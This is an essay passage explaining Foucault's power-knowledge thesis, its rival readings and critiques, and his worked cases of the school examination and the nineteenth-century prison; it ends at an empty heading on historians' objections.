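# Foucault's power-knowledge thesis: its meaning, its rival readings and its application to AI research

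## What Foucault claimed about power and knowledge

In the 1970s, Michel Foucault used the term power-knowledge (*pouvoir-savoir*) for relations in which exercising power and forming knowledge depend on each other. Foucault (1926–1984) was a French historian and philosopher who held a chair in the history of systems of thought at the Collège de France in Paris. Most of his books are histories of madness, clinical medicine, the prison and sexuality. Many of them deal with the human sciences, fields such as psychiatry and criminology that study people. His books have been influential well beyond philosophy, as the entry *Michel Foucault* (2003) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

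Foucault's best-known statement of the idea is about a page long (pp. 27–28 of the English edition) and appears in the opening chapter of *Discipline and Punish* (1975), a history of how imprisonment replaced public torture and execution in France. In that chapter, he explains how he means to write the history. He first says that perhaps we should drop the old belief that knowledge can exist only where power relations are suspended. He then replaces that belief with four claims, all in a single sentence, which differ considerably in strength.

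The mildest claim is that power produces knowledge. Foucault adds in brackets that he means more than rulers encouraging knowledge because it serves them or applying it because it is useful, as when a king pays astronomers for better navigation tables. A better example comes from his lecture of 28 March 1973, which Harcourt (2023) reprinted in *Readings for EHESS Graduate Seminar*. Foucault said that from the end of the eighteenth century, French prefects, prosecutors and police officials had a standing duty to report to their superiors on what their orders had brought about and what needed correcting. Higher offices then abstracted from these reports and made counts. Under the old monarchy, the police chief Sartine had sent his minister scattered news of individuals, but from the 1820s the Ministry of Justice published annual statistics. Officials thus created a new body of information,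 and a new object of study, through ordinary governing, without anyone having to commission a science of crime.

In a widely quoted phrase, Foucault says that power and knowledge "directly imply one another". He explains that a field of knowledge forms along with every power relation, and that there is no knowledge that does not "presuppose and constitute at the same time" power relations.

These two claims go much further than the claim that power produces knowledge, which could be true even if it happened only occasionally, or only in prisons and ministries. "No power relation without" and "no knowledge that does not" allow no exceptions. One order given and obeyed with no field of knowledge attached would refute the first, and one piece of knowledge that neither depends on a power relation nor creates one would refute the second. Foucault also doesn't limit the sentence to the human sciences,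 so as written it covers number theory as well as criminology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more careful version, on which the goals of power and of knowledge are inseparable "at least for the study of human beings". That is probably the most that *Discipline and Punish* could establish, since its evidence comes from the study and management of people.

"Presuppose and constitute" also describes two relations that run in opposite directions. Knowledge presupposes power relations if it can form only where they already exist, and it constitutes them if it then creates new ones. Psychiatry may be the easiest example. Doctors learned much of what they knew about madness in asylums, where they already had charge of the patients. A French law of 1838 then made the psychiatrist an expert whom the authorities had to consult before confining anyone. In the 1973 lecture, Foucault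 treated this as part of a wider change. He said that the older type of scholar had no power in society beyond speaking the truth and giving advice, whereas nineteenth-century professors, laboratory directors and physicians held positions in which knowledge itself gave them authority over others.

Foucault concludes that historians should treat the knower, the things to be known and the ways of knowing them as effects of power-knowledge and of its changes over time, rather than start from a knower and ask whether that person was free of the system of power. This whole argument comes before the book's historical chapters, among rules for how to study punishment, and it opens with "perhaps". It could therefore be either a general theory of knowledge or a working assumption, justified if the history written with its help turns out well.

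### Plato and Bacon

In his lectures "Truth and Juridical Forms" (1973), Foucault traced the history of a belief he wanted to give up, that knowledge requires renouncing power. He began with Sophocles' *Oedipus the King*. His Oedipus is above all a tyrant who rules because of what he can find out. He solved the riddle of the Sphinx without help from gods or citizens, and he keeps reminding everyone of it. By the end of the play, the truth has come from a prophet who speaks for the gods and a slave who remembers what he saw, and Oedipus, for all his knowledge, turns out to have known nothing. On Foucault's account, it became a lasting Western myth with Plato that power is blind and that whoever wants knowledge must renounce power. Foucault credited Nietzsche with beginning to demolish this myth.

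He returned to this point in "Prison Talk", a June 1975 interview published in English in *Power/Knowledge* (1980). There he blamed humanism for the assumption that people cease to know once they gain power, and that only someone shut away with his meditations, like Descartes in his heated room, can discover the truth. Anyone who gives up this assumption can no longer use distance from power as the test of knowledge, but need not accept that whatever the powerful believe is knowledge.

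Foucault's thesis differs from the saying "knowledge is power", which people have repeated since Francis Bacon, the English philosopher of the early seventeenth century. Bacon's idea, as it is usually understood, treats knowledge and power as separate things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an engineering model, in which knowledge is an instrument of power but each exists quite independently of the other. People acquire knowledge first and can then choose to use it to gain power. For example, an engineer who learns how water behaves can build a dam, but the hydraulics would be just as sound if nobody ever built one, and the dam's owner need not understand them.

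Foucault sees no such interval. A warder who keeps a file on a prisoner's conduct is governing the prisoner by keeping it, and has something to write down only because the prisoner is under the warder's control. Colin Gordon, who edited *Power/Knowledge*, adds a contrast of period and subject in the afterword. Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, of the Frankfurt School of critical theory, began their account of reason and domination with Bacon and the mastery of nature, while Foucault's histories keep returning to the decades around 1800 and to techniques for governing people.

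### *Savoir* and *connaissance*

Foucault used two French words, *connaissance* and *savoir*, that are both translated as "knowledge" in the English version of the passage. *Connaissance* is what a particular knower or science knows, such as that this patient has a fever or that this compound dissolves in water. *Savoir* is the organized field that makes such claims possible, including its objects, its procedures and its standards for what counts as a sensible question. In the French text, power produces *savoir*, each power relation comes with a field of *savoir*, and *savoir* presupposes and constitutes power relations. Foucault switches to *connaissance* only when he comes to the consequences, saying that power-knowledge determines its possible forms and domains. Because the translation uses one word for both, a reader can easily take him to be repeating himself, or to be saying that power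 determines what is true.

The idea of such a field goes back to his books of the 1960s. In *The Order of Things* (1966) he had argued that an *episteme* organizes the academic knowledge of each period and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michel Foucault*, governs what kind of statements can be taken as true. A statement that can be taken as true may still be false. In "Prison Talk", Foucault said that an eighteenth-century court asked whether the accused had done the deed, and once that was settled the penalty followed from a tariff. In the nineteenth century people began to ask a new question, about what sort of individual had committed the crime. Doctors and judges could then say things that would have had no place in an earlier trial, for example that a man was dangerous by character or that his upbringing had made him a thief. Some of these statements may have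 been true and others false, and showing that the prison and the courts gave rise to the question does not settle which were true.

Gordon's afterword to *Power/Knowledge* traces this way of thinking to Georges Canguilhem, a historian of biology who sponsored Foucault's doctoral thesis. Canguilhem treated sciences as practices governed by the norm of trying to formulate true propositions. On this view, a discourse is scientific because of its relation to truth, and it can have that relation even if many of its propositions are false.

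The distinction protects Foucault from the crude objection that he must think two and two make four because somebody in authority said so, but I would not rely on it too heavily.

Whoever shapes a field also shapes which truths people will look for. Gordon makes the stronger claim that power in a certain manner constitutes "the very field of that truth". Even this does not settle whether a given statement within the field is true.

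### From the 1971–72 lectures to the English slash

Foucault developed the idea in lectures before he put it in a book. His second course at the Collège de France, *Penal Theories and Institutions*, consisted of thirteen lectures between 24 November 1971 and 8 March 1972. As Ewald and Harcourt (2023) explain in *Situation du cours*, the course continued a study of legal institutions that he had begun the year before, and it introduced the medieval "inquiry" as a theme. He was interested in how a practice of justice could supply a form for finding out the truth.

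The Collège de France's *Histoire des systèmes de pensée* gives Foucault's working hypothesis for the course. He proposed that power relations do more than help, hinder, distort or limit knowledge, and that interests and ideologies are not the only link between the two. On this hypothesis, no *savoir* forms without a system of communication, recording, accumulation and displacement, and such a system is in itself a form of power. This is more useful than the famous sentence of 1975 in that it gives a reason, which is that somebody has to collect the reports, store them and move them about. The weak point is the phrase "in itself a form of power", because the thesis becomes nearly trivial if any archive or postal service counts as one.

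In the lecture of March 1973, Foucault argued against the idea that power can affect knowledge only by producing ideology. He claimed that *savoir* forms wherever someone exercises power, and that every *savoir* makes some exercise of power possible. He added that the two are bound together through a complex interplay, "not in the mode of identity". "Prison Talk" repeats the two universal claims more plainly: power cannot operate without knowledge, and knowledge necessarily produces power. His example there is the university hierarchy, which he considered the most visible and least dangerous form of the connection.

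The first volume of *The History of Sexuality* (1976), subtitled *La volonté de savoir* (the will to know) in French, extended Foucault's analysis to medicine, psychology and the other sciences of sex. He argued that doctors have power through what they know about their patients, but that power also works through self-knowledge, because people who learn the norms of a science of sexuality begin to watch and correct themselves.

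The slash in "power/knowledge" is an English addition. The French term has a hyphen, and Foucault varied the word order, also using *savoir-pouvoir* (knowledge-power) in his lectures of the early 1970s. The English form comes from the title of the 1980 collection *Power/Knowledge*, which Gordon explains in the preface that he took from *pouvoir-savoir*. A slash can suggest that power and knowledge are two names for one thing, but Gordon describes their relation as "mutual enwrapping, interaction and interdependence", which requires two things. This description appears in his afterword, which he warns Foucault did not authorize.

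### What "imply" can mean

The verb in the central phrase, "imply" (*s'impliquent* in French), is ambiguous in both languages. If it means "entail", then wherever there is power there is knowledge, and vice versa. The two would be inseparable but still distinct, just as a triangle has three equal sides whenever it has three equal angles, although sides are not angles. If it means "involve", each plays a part in how the other works. If it means "presuppose", each is a condition for the other. This last sense risks circularity, because neither could start if each required the other to exist first. The problem is avoided if they arise together or build each other up by turns.

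Foucault's other verbs do not settle how power and knowledge are related. Within about a page of "Prison Talk" he says that power creates knowledge, that knowledge induces effects of power, and that the two are "integrated with one another". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that we never find one without the other and that neither has causal priority. This is hard to square with a sentence that begins by saying power produces knowledge, unless each produces the other.

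Readers have interpreted the thesis in three ways. On the identity reading, knowledge is power, or is only an effect of it. On the mutual-conditioning reading, power and knowledge are distinct, and each helps to produce or sustain the other. On the correlation reading, Foucault claims only that the two occur and change together, and leaves open which explains which.

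## Power that produces as well as forbids

Even the mildest of Foucault's claims, that power produces knowledge, requires an account in which power can produce something. Foucault thought the usual account, the juridical model, left no room for this. In *The History of Sexuality* (1976, in English 1978) he called it "juridico-discursive" because in it power consists in laying down the law.

On the juridical model, power works by prohibition. Someone in authority divides conduct into the permitted and the forbidden, and threatens those who disobey. Censors also stop people from speaking of the forbidden act and deny that it exists. Power takes the same form everywhere, so a king, a father and a schoolmaster differ only in the scale of their power, and those under them can only obey.

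Foucault traced the model to the history of monarchy. Medieval kings built their rule among feudal lords with conflicting claims to land, arms and service, and won acceptance partly by presenting themselves as arbiters who kept the peace through law. Later critics continued to think of power in terms of law. Those of the eighteenth century accused the French crown of overstepping the law. More radical critics in the nineteenth century said that the law itself was a form of violence that benefited a few, but they still assumed that power should ideally be lawful. Foucault concluded that in political thought "we still have not cut off the head of the king". He also suggested that people tolerate power only if much of it stays hidden, and so prefer to see it as a mere limit on their freedom. He presented this second explanation as nearly self-evident and gave no evidence for it, so the historical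 one is stronger.

### Three centuries of talk about sex

Foucault tested the model on sex because power seemed to work by prohibition there more than anywhere else. What he called the repressive hypothesis holds that Europeans spoke of sex fairly freely until the early seventeenth century, that the rising bourgeoisie then silenced such talk, and that modern societies have only begun to free themselves. One popular explanation for the silence was that capitalism required people to put their energy into work rather than pleasure.

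He raised three doubts about this story, asking whether repression had grown since the seventeenth century, whether power in modern societies works mainly by repressing, and whether the people who denounce repression are outside the arrangement they attack or part of it. He argued that bans and censorship were part of a larger effort to make people talk about sex and to keep track of what they said. He didn't deny that authorities had banned and censored a great deal, or claim that they had done so less than before.

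Foucault's earliest example is the Catholic confessional. Older manuals had required confessors to ask about exact sexual postures and caresses. Confessors gradually stopped doing so after the Council of Trent, which reformed the Church in the sixteenth century in response to Protestantism. Their questions became more discreet, but penitents had to report more, because sins of the flesh came to include thoughts, desires, daydreams and even dreams, if the dreamer had consented to them on waking.

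In the eighteenth century governments also began to see the people they ruled as a population, with birth rates, life expectancies and patterns of illness. They studied the age at which people married, how many children were illegitimate and how couples avoided having children. Secondary schools seemed hardly to mention sex, but the people who built and organized them thought about it constantly when they planned the buildings and wrote the rules. By the nineteenth century, Foucault argued, this attention had produced four types of person for experts to study and manage: the hysterical woman, the masturbating child, the couple who limit their births and the perverse adult.

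Most of this evidence shows what authorities demanded, and people may not have complied. Foucault admitted that the full demands of the new confession can have reached only a tiny elite, since most Catholics confessed rarely, but he thought the important point was that the Church had made the duty an ideal for everyone. Official talk about sex could also have grown alongside repression, because officials who want to stamp out a practice have good reason to study it. The history therefore doesn't settle how severely modern societies repressed sex, but it is strong evidence against the idea that repression accounts for everything they did about it.

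The power-knowledge thesis requires that exercising power include more than forbidding. If power could only forbid, the people exercising it could suppress knowledge, distort it or keep it secret, but the knowledge would have to come from somewhere else. Yet confessors, administrators and doctors obtained answers, compiled figures and drew up categories that nobody had before, and they did this while directing other people.

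Administrators who studied population were often trying to raise or lower the birth rate as circumstances required, rather than enforcing a ban. A defender of the juridical model would therefore struggle to argue that all this information merely helped officials to enforce the law. Making that argument would also mean accepting that officials needed questioning and recording to achieve what a prohibition could not achieve alone.

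The argument shows that power can produce knowledge, but not that it always does or that all knowledge depends on power, as *Discipline and Punish* claims. In the interview "Truth and Power" (1977), Foucault also asked whether anyone would obey a power that only ever said no. He answered that people accept power because it also "induces pleasure, forms knowledge, produces discourse". Fear is an obvious alternative explanation, at least under some regimes, and this argument is weaker than the one from the history of sex.

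### Power without an owner or an author

In place of the juridical model, Foucault describes power as consisting primarily of a great many unequal relations of force, which are always shifting and which support or obstruct one another (pp. 92–96 of the English edition). He doesn't equate power with the institutions that keep citizens obedient, a rule that subjugates them, or the domination of one group over another. He calls these "terminal forms", the shapes that power eventually takes. When he says that power is everywhere, he means that it comes from everywhere, not that a single power embraces everything.

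People therefore exercise power but do not own it. An owner keeps property without doing anything, but a doctor's power over a family exists only in the doctor's advice and warnings and the family's response to them, all of which can change. Doctors at first advised parents on how to watch over their children's sexuality, but psychiatrists who dealt with the child later began to question the parents' own sexuality.

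Foucault also holds that power relations exist inside economic, sexual and knowledge relationships rather than on top of them. When he says that power "comes from below", he means that large-scale domination rests on relations in families, workshops and small groups that it did not create. The family, for example, had its own organization and was not a miniature state with the father as the king's deputy. That organization allowed governments that wanted more births, or fewer, to work through the family.

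The most puzzling proposition is that power relations are "both intentional and nonsubjective". People always exercise power with an aim, which they often state openly. The overall pattern may also make sense, even though nobody designed it. A priest wants a complete confession, a doctor wants a healthy child and a minister wants a larger workforce. Together, without intending to, they may help to create a society in which people look to their sexuality to learn who they are.

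Foucault says little about how power becomes organized without anyone planning it. He writes that tactics attract and propagate one another, which describes the result without explaining it. Anyone who denies that power has a central authority still has to say who does the disciplining. The most plausible answer is that many people, each with their own purposes, find the same techniques useful and copy them. This is compatible with Foucault's view, though it gives individual choices a larger role than his wording suggests.

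Finally, Foucault says that "where there is power, there is resistance", and that the resistance comes from within the power relation. Nineteenth-century psychiatrists and jurists wrote at length about homosexuals as a species of person. Their writing made possible both much closer social control and what Foucault calls a "reverse" discourse. People whom doctors had classified as homosexual began to speak for themselves and to demand recognition as legitimate or natural, often in the same medical vocabulary.

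### Action upon actions

Six years later, Foucault (1982), in *The Subject and Power*, gave a more usable definition of power. To exercise power is to act upon the actual or possible actions of others. A person can do this by inciting or seducing them, by making an action easier or harder, or, in the extreme case, by forbidding it absolutely. Foucault compares power in general to government in the broad sixteenth-century sense, which covered governing children, souls, families and the sick as well as states.

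Foucault separates power in this sense from what he calls capacity, the ability to modify, use, consume or destroy things, which comes from the body or from tools. The saying "knowledge is power" is largely about capacity, such as an engineer's ability to build a dam, whereas Foucault's thesis is about power over people. This distinction is a problem for his claim that all knowledge presupposes and constitutes power relations, because much knowledge seems to give its owner only capacity.

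Foucault has a partial answer. He says that capacities, communication and power relations are different kinds of relationship, but in practice they overlap and make use of one another. A school combines all three, since pupils acquire abilities through lessons, questions and coded signs, under a regime of enclosure, surveillance, reward and punishment. Someone who can analyse a chemical compound probably learned to do it in a school. This connects the learning to power relations, but it doesn't show that chemical analysis itself creates power relations.

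Power also differs from violence, which acts directly on a body. A power relation requires that the other person still be able to act, and in more than one way. Foucault therefore says that power is exercised "only over free subjects, and only insofar as they are free". He gives the example of a slave in chains, who is under physical constraint rather than in a power relation. A slave whom the master has unchained and ordered into the fields can work slowly, pretend to be ill, run away or fight, and the master has to take account of these possibilities. Threats, rewards and supervision then become exercises of power. The definition thus depends on who or what counts as able to act otherwise, which is open to dispute when an AI model is being governed.

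Foucault described power in 1976 as a field of forces that shapes people, and in 1982 as something people do to other people who are free. The philosopher Amy Allen, in a chapter of Kidd, Medina and Pohlhaus's *The Routledge Handbook of Epistemic Injustice* (2017), argues that these descriptions cover two aspects of one thing, though they can look like two different theories. Constitutive power makes people into subjects of a certain kind and ties them to an identity. Agential power is the power someone exercises by constraining or influencing what another person does. Allen connects them through Foucault's notion of subjection (*assujettissement*), which means both becoming a subject, with a sense of who one is, and becoming subject to somebody else.

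Confession shows how agential and constitutive power work together. A priest who tells a penitent what to do exercises agential power. But penitents can follow such guidance only once they have learned to search themselves for hidden desires and to regard these as the truth about themselves. Years of confession form this habit, and that shaping is constitutive power. A penitent with the habit can still lie, keep silent or leave the Church.

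This last point also explains how power can form people and still act on them as free. Patton (1989) argues in *Taylor and Foucault on Power and Freedom* that the freedom Foucault requires is only the ability to respond in one way or another, and a being with that ability need not have formed itself. Patton finds the same structure in the earlier books, where discipline works on bodies that have forces of their own, much as power in the 1982 essay works on people who are free. He is probably right about the structure, but the 1982 essay adds an important test for when a relation stops being one of power.

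### Repression as one form of power

Calling power "productive" describes what it does without praising it. The campaigns to manage the sexual conduct of populations were highly productive, in that they generated observations, theories and new habits, but Foucault says they later supported the racism of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

Foucault also did not think that repression was an illusion. He had studied it closely in his 1971–72 course, *Penal Theories and Institutions*, and readers disagree about what he made of it there. Harcourt's *Epilogue* describes a seminar debate on the lectures between two French philosophers, Étienne Balibar and François Ewald. Balibar found that Foucault put power and the state's institutions on the same level, and often used one term in place of the other. On this reading, the lectures are fairly close to the work of the Marxist philosopher Louis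 Althusser, who wrote of "repressive state apparatuses" such as the courts and the police.

Ewald read the lectures as an analysis of repression as one form of power, alongside discipline and others. The main case is the Nu-pieds rebellion in Normandy in 1639, which Chancellor Séguier put down on behalf of Richelieu, the king's chief minister. Séguier singled out some rebels as enemies and spared others. He combined the authority to judge with the command of troops, which Foucault calls "armed justice", and he also used ceremony and the long wait for a sentence. On Ewald's reading, the outcome was a new form of power, the administrative state, rather than a return to the old order.

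If Ewald is right, even armed repression can be productive, and the same event can involve both repressive and productive power. A military campaign, for example, can crush a revolt and also create an administration. Harcourt takes something from both readings. He thinks Foucault dwelt on state institutions because political debate after May 1968 was conducted in those terms, and that Foucault used those terms to work towards his own account of power. According to Harcourt, Foucault began to move beyond the repressive model as early as April 1972, after visiting Attica prison in New York State.

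### Whether the concept excludes anything

Critics have complained that a concept this broad explains nothing. It covers almost all ordinary dealings between people, since requests, advertisements, warnings and greetings all act upon other people's actions. Patton, who defends Foucault, calls the definition "extremely broad". It does exclude capacity over things and sheer physical constraint. Foucault also wants to distinguish power from communication, but he says that communicating is always a way of acting upon someone, so the distinction is weak.

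A term that marks out a field of study can be broad without this being a serious fault. Foucault lists what has to be established in each case, including which differences of law, wealth or skill allow some people to act upon others, and what they are trying to achieve. The answers may explain something, but finding power in a hospital or a laboratory does not explain anything by itself, because it shows a historian only that people there influence one another's conduct.

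Steven Lukes, a political theorist and author of *Power: A Radical View* (1974), has made a related complaint about constitutive power. He argues that the claim that power forms subjects may amount to no more than the familiar sociological point that people grow up into roles their culture provides. As a general thesis, it is indeed hard to distinguish from that point. Foucault goes further in his histories because he makes claims that could be wrong, about when particular kinds of person appeared and which techniques helped to create them.

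Another objection is that the concept excludes too much. Foucault says that slavery is not a power relation when the slave is in chains and can do nothing. Some sociologists find it absurd to say that slavery is not a power relation, since they see the master's hold over the slave as the most extreme case of power. But this objection ignores the condition about chains, and most of what masters did to slaves was an exercise of power under Foucault's definition. He may still be drawing the line in an awkward place, because chains usually serve to make the master's other orders effective.

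Lukes suggests that the supreme exercise of power may be to give people the desires one wants them to have, so that they comply willingly and never resist. Foucault can count this as power, since constitutive power forms desires. But his claim that "where there is power, there is resistance" seems to be false of contented subjects. In a January 1984 interview, he makes the weaker claim that a power relation requires the *possibility* of resistance. The weaker claim is preferable because it is consistent with Lukes's example.

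### Power and the freedom it thwarts

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued in "Foucault on Freedom and Truth" (1984) that Foucault's concept of power is incoherent. For Taylor, exercising power means imposing something on someone who already has desires and purposes. These must be significant, so being kept from one's family counts as a loss of freedom but being kept from a favourite brand of soap powder does not. Removing such an imposition is liberation, so the concept of power makes no sense without the idea of liberation. Yet Foucault seemed to want to discredit the idea of liberation from power.

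Patton answers that Taylor has replaced Foucault's concept of power with his own. Taylor uses "power" and "domination" interchangeably, and by freedom he means negative freedom, the absence of interference by others. Foucault's definition relies on freedom as an ability to act, which Patton calls positive freedom. A power relation exists only if people keep this ability, whereas Taylor is thinking of the freedom they would gain if the power were gone. A piano teacher, for example, restricts what a pupil does every afternoon but also adds to what the pupil is able to do.

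This refutes the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't show that power and freedom never conflict. Patton grants that at least some exercises of power reduce negative freedom. Taylor also argues that Foucault cannot free anyone from a false belief about an authentic sexuality unless he accepts that beliefs can be true or false, but that is an objection to Foucault's view of truth rather than of power.

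A reader may still want a reason to prefer Foucault's concept of power to Taylor's. Tiisala, in *Power and Freedom in the Space of Reasons*, notes wide agreement that Foucault never properly justified his view that power and freedom are entangled, and tries to supply the missing argument. People need concepts to govern themselves by reasons. They acquire concepts by taking part in a shared practice whose rules they mostly cannot state, and these unstated rules limit what they can think and intend. On this argument, nobody is a free reasoner before being subject to others. The argument makes a good case that people depend on one another, but whether that dependence counts as power is largely a matter of how broadly one defines the word.

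### A standard for criticizing power

If power is everywhere and forms even its critics, it is unclear on what grounds anyone could object to it. The American philosopher Nancy Fraser praised Foucault's histories but argued that he had no way to tell acceptable forms of power from unacceptable ones. The German social theorist Jürgen Habermas accused him of "arbitrary partisanship". Both thought he plainly condemned what he described and should have explained why.

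Freyenhagen (2026), in *A minimum of domination*, replies that Foucault stated his standard openly in the interview of January 1984. Foucault says there that no society can do without power relations, and that the task is to conduct them "with a minimum of domination". Domination exists when power relations have become so fixed that the people under them have little room to change anything. Foucault's example is marriage in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A wife could deceive her husband, take his money or refuse him sex, but these tricks never reversed the situation.

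The example raises a question about the slave in chains. If the wife has some freedom and is still dominated, domination can't simply be the absence of a power relation. Freyenhagen finds support in Foucault's remarks both for and against this conclusion, and proposes a continuum as the most coherent reconstruction. It runs from open games, in which either side can resist and the roles can be reversed, to complete domination, and a relation is worse the closer it comes to domination. A professor's authority over a student lies between the two ends, since the student can contest a mark or make a formal complaint.

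Freyenhagen also distinguishes *states* of domination from *effects* of domination. Someone in chains is in a state of domination whatever he believes. Effects of domination arise when people take a relation to be natural or unchangeable, and their acceptance helps to fix it in place. Historical criticism can make a practical difference to these effects, because showing how recent a classification is, and how it came about, may weaken people's belief that it could not be otherwise.

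This answers Fraser's complaint that Foucault had no standard, at least for the last years of his life. He stated the standard most clearly in interviews well after *Discipline and Punish*, and it is less certain that it guided the earlier books. He also never gave it a philosophical foundation. Freyenhagen thinks that those who demand one have a narrow view of criticism, and that a person can oppose an evil without first deriving its badness from a principle.

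In practice, reversibility is also an imperfect measure of how bad a relation is. A two-year-old cannot change places with a parent, and an unconscious patient cannot resist a surgeon, but neither relation is an evil in the way the nineteenth-century marriage was. Freyenhagen allows that some domination may be the lesser evil, as when people restrain a man to prevent a rape. But "lesser evil" seems the wrong description of ordinary parenting, which Freyenhagen agrees need not be wrong at all. To tell these cases apart, we have to ask further questions, such as whether the arrangement serves the person under it and whether it is meant to end, and we cannot answer them using Foucault's standard.

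## The examination as a worked case, and how far it generalizes

The examination, a procedure for watching, testing, recording and ranking individuals, is the main example of power-knowledge in Foucault's *Discipline and Punish* (1975, in English 1977). He describes it as combining two techniques. In hierarchical observation, supervisors watch people and report what they see to their own superiors. In normalizing judgement, they place each person on a scale relative to a standard. Unlike a criminal court, which decides whether an act was permitted or forbidden, a teacher marking essays ranks them, so a pupil who has broken no rule can still fall short.

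The École Militaire, an eighteenth-century French military school, used both techniques at once. Officers and teachers reported on the pupils at short intervals and sorted them into classes. The "very good" wore a silver epaulette and the "bad" wore one of brown wool. A pupil's class also determined his possible punishments. The best pupils faced only arrest or prison, as soldiers did, while the worst could be put in a dark dungeon. New reports moved pupils up or down. The epaulette thus recorded a judgement about the pupil and was also part of his treatment.

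### One pupil in the register

The most detailed school rules Foucault quotes come from the Brothers of the Christian Schools, a Catholic teaching order. The example below applies those rules to an imaginary pupil.

The boy's teacher examines him in spelling on the first day of the week, in arithmetic on the second, and on the third in catechism in the morning and handwriting in the afternoon. Each test makes him visible as an individual. Foucault sees this as the reversal of an older arrangement, in which kings displayed themselves in ceremonies and their subjects could remain unseen. His symbol of the change is a military review of 1666, at which Louis XIV inspected 18,000 men. The king was still on show, but so were the soldiers, drawn up in exact ranks. In the school examination, only the pupil has to be seen, and the teacher needs no ceremony.

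The teacher then writes down what he has found. Foucault quotes another school text, which describes a register of children's habits and their progress in piety, catechism and letters that teachers could consult later. Suppose the boy's school keeps such a register, and that he is quick at sums and slow at handwriting. A teacher can call him slow only by comparison with other boys, whose results are in the register. A monthly examination also picks out the pupils who are ready for the inspector, and he is not among them. On Foucault's account, the standard he has missed could be a minimum, an average or an ideal.

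The boy is now a "case", an individual described by his particular mixture of abilities and faults. For a judge or a confessor, a case had been the set of circumstances surrounding an act. The teacher also uses the description to decide what to do next. Jean-Baptiste de La Salle, the founder of the order, recommended extra writing for children who had not written what they should, so the punishment consists of more practice. The boy can cancel it with points earned for good work. If the imposition is set at six points and he hands in a privilege worth ten, the teacher gives him four back. If he does the extra pages, the teacher has new handwriting to mark and a new result for the register.

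By examining a boy's handwriting, the teacher learns about that boy, and by examining enough boys he learns how children in general acquire handwriting. Foucault contrasts this with the masterpiece that ended a guild apprenticeship, which only certified a skill already learned. Repeated school examinations gave the teacher information about his pupils that he could use himself, and Foucault thinks a science of teaching began with this practice.

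The teacher's power and his knowledge depend on each other. He could hardly have collected comparable results every week from children who were free to wander off, and without the results he could not have fitted the work to each child. This is as close as the book comes to demonstrating that knowledge can both presuppose and constitute power relations. The knowledge may still be poor. If the boy is short-sighted and the teacher has put him down as lazy, more tests will confirm that his handwriting is bad without revealing why.

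Hospitals followed a similar course. From 1661 the Hôtel-Dieu hospital in Paris required its physician to visit every day. It added afternoon visits to some of the seriously ill in 1687 and appointed a resident physician in 1771. Doctors gained authority over the religious staff, who had run the wards, and a constant supply of patients to compare. With hospital registers, doctors could find one patient among many and use each patient's results in calculations about all of them.

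Foucault admits that most of these techniques were old. In the chapter *Panopticism* he says that in the eighteenth century people combined them in hospitals, schools and later workshops until knowledge and power could "regularly reinforce one another in a circular process". If this circular process was new, power and knowledge must often have existed before without reinforcing each other in this way. Foucault's best example therefore supports a narrower claim than his sentence about all power and all knowledge.

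### The prisoner and the delinquent

In the later chapters of *Discipline and Punish*, Foucault finds the same cycle in the French prisons of the nineteenth century. A court convicted a man of an act, such as theft, and sent him to prison. In law the prison had only to deprive him of his liberty. Reformers wanted the staff to change him as well, and for this they needed to know much more than the verdict. In 1841 the government required a uniform report on each inmate, with observations from the governor or head warder, the chaplain and the instructor. Charles Lucas, a leading prison reformer, wanted the inquiry into each man to begin before his trial and to cover his psychology, social position and upbringing.

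Foucault calls the person in such a file the *delinquent*. Unlike an offender, who has simply committed an offence, a delinquent is someone whose whole life explains the offence and who was in a sense already criminal before committing it. On this view, a bad upbringing makes a man less responsible for what he did, but it could also justify a stricter regime because it suggests that he will do it again.

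The doctor Guillaume Ferrus divided convicts into three types and prescribed a regime for each, so a warder who knew a prisoner's type also knew how to treat him. Intelligent but perverted convicts were to live in isolation day and night, and to wear a light mask of metal netting when they had to meet others. Those led astray by weakness or laziness were to work together by day and sleep apart. The least capable were to live in small groups under close watch. Foucault concludes from such work that criminology had become possible.

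One of the former prisoners in the book was a gilder who had served a sentence for theft. After his release, the police made him live in Rouen. Employers turned him away because he was an ex-convict, and the police would not let him look for work elsewhere. The town hall gave him eight days' work in the cemeteries at fourteen sous a day. He told the court that he ate more than two pounds of bread a day at five sous a pound, which left him less than four sous for lodging, laundry and everything else. He met another pauper, Lemaître, and began stealing again. No lawyer would defend him, so he told the court his life story himself.

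The gilder was put under surveillance after his first conviction. He lost his trade as a result, and his poverty then contributed to a second arrest. An official reading his file could take the second theft as proof of a criminal character, and every entry might have been accurate. In court, the gilder used his life story to argue that the surveillance had driven him to steal again. He was defending himself and had already stolen once before the surveillance began, so his account can't settle the matter. But it does show how officials can help produce the conduct they then record as evidence about a person.

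### What Foucault documents and what he infers

Foucault says that the prison "fabricated" delinquents, meaning both that prisons sent people back to crime and that prison staff introduced the delinquent as a kind of person whom judges and experts then had to consider. He has good evidence for the second claim in the reports and classifications.

For the first, Foucault relies largely on figures that critics of the prison were using between 1820 and 1845. According to one speaker in a parliamentary debate of 1831, courts had reconvicted 38 per cent of those who left the *maisons centrales*, the main prisons for longer sentences. Repeat offenders made up 1,486 of 7,223 convicted criminals in 1835, or about 21 per cent, and 1,821 of 7,195 in 1844, or about 25 per cent.

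These figures show that prisons often failed to reform people, but not that they made them worse. The people judges sent to prison may already have been more likely to offend than the people they did not imprison. Better records could also have raised the numbers, because a clerk could count someone as a repeat offender only after linking him to an earlier conviction. Foucault recognizes that a historian would have to measure the effect of imprisonment on crime as a whole, but he does not measure it himself.

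His evidence is also much better on what officials planned than on how prisons worked. The best-known plan is the Panopticon, a circular prison designed by the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham. A guard in a central tower could see into every cell, and the inmates could never tell whether he was looking, so they would have to behave as if he always was. But an 1842 newspaper that Foucault quotes describes thirty to forty supervisors relying on informers to keep some kind of order among 1,000 to 1,500 convicts. Another critic complained that the prisons brought hundreds of convicts together in workshops and dormitories. These prisoners lived under discipline, but they can hardly have felt constantly visible.

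Foucault's boldest inference is that the prison's failure was useful. He shows that reformers kept prescribing the same remedies, and that a French commission of 1945 repeated principles from the 1830s and 1840s almost word for word. He suggests that the prison may have survived because it separated a known group of delinquents from other lawbreakers, which let the authorities treat the two groups differently. The repetition is well documented, but it doesn't establish this explanation. Prisons may also have survived because the public wanted criminals punished, or because nobody could agree on a replacement. To support Foucault's explanation, a historian would have to show who benefited from delinquency and how that benefit helped keep prisons open.

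### The historians' objections

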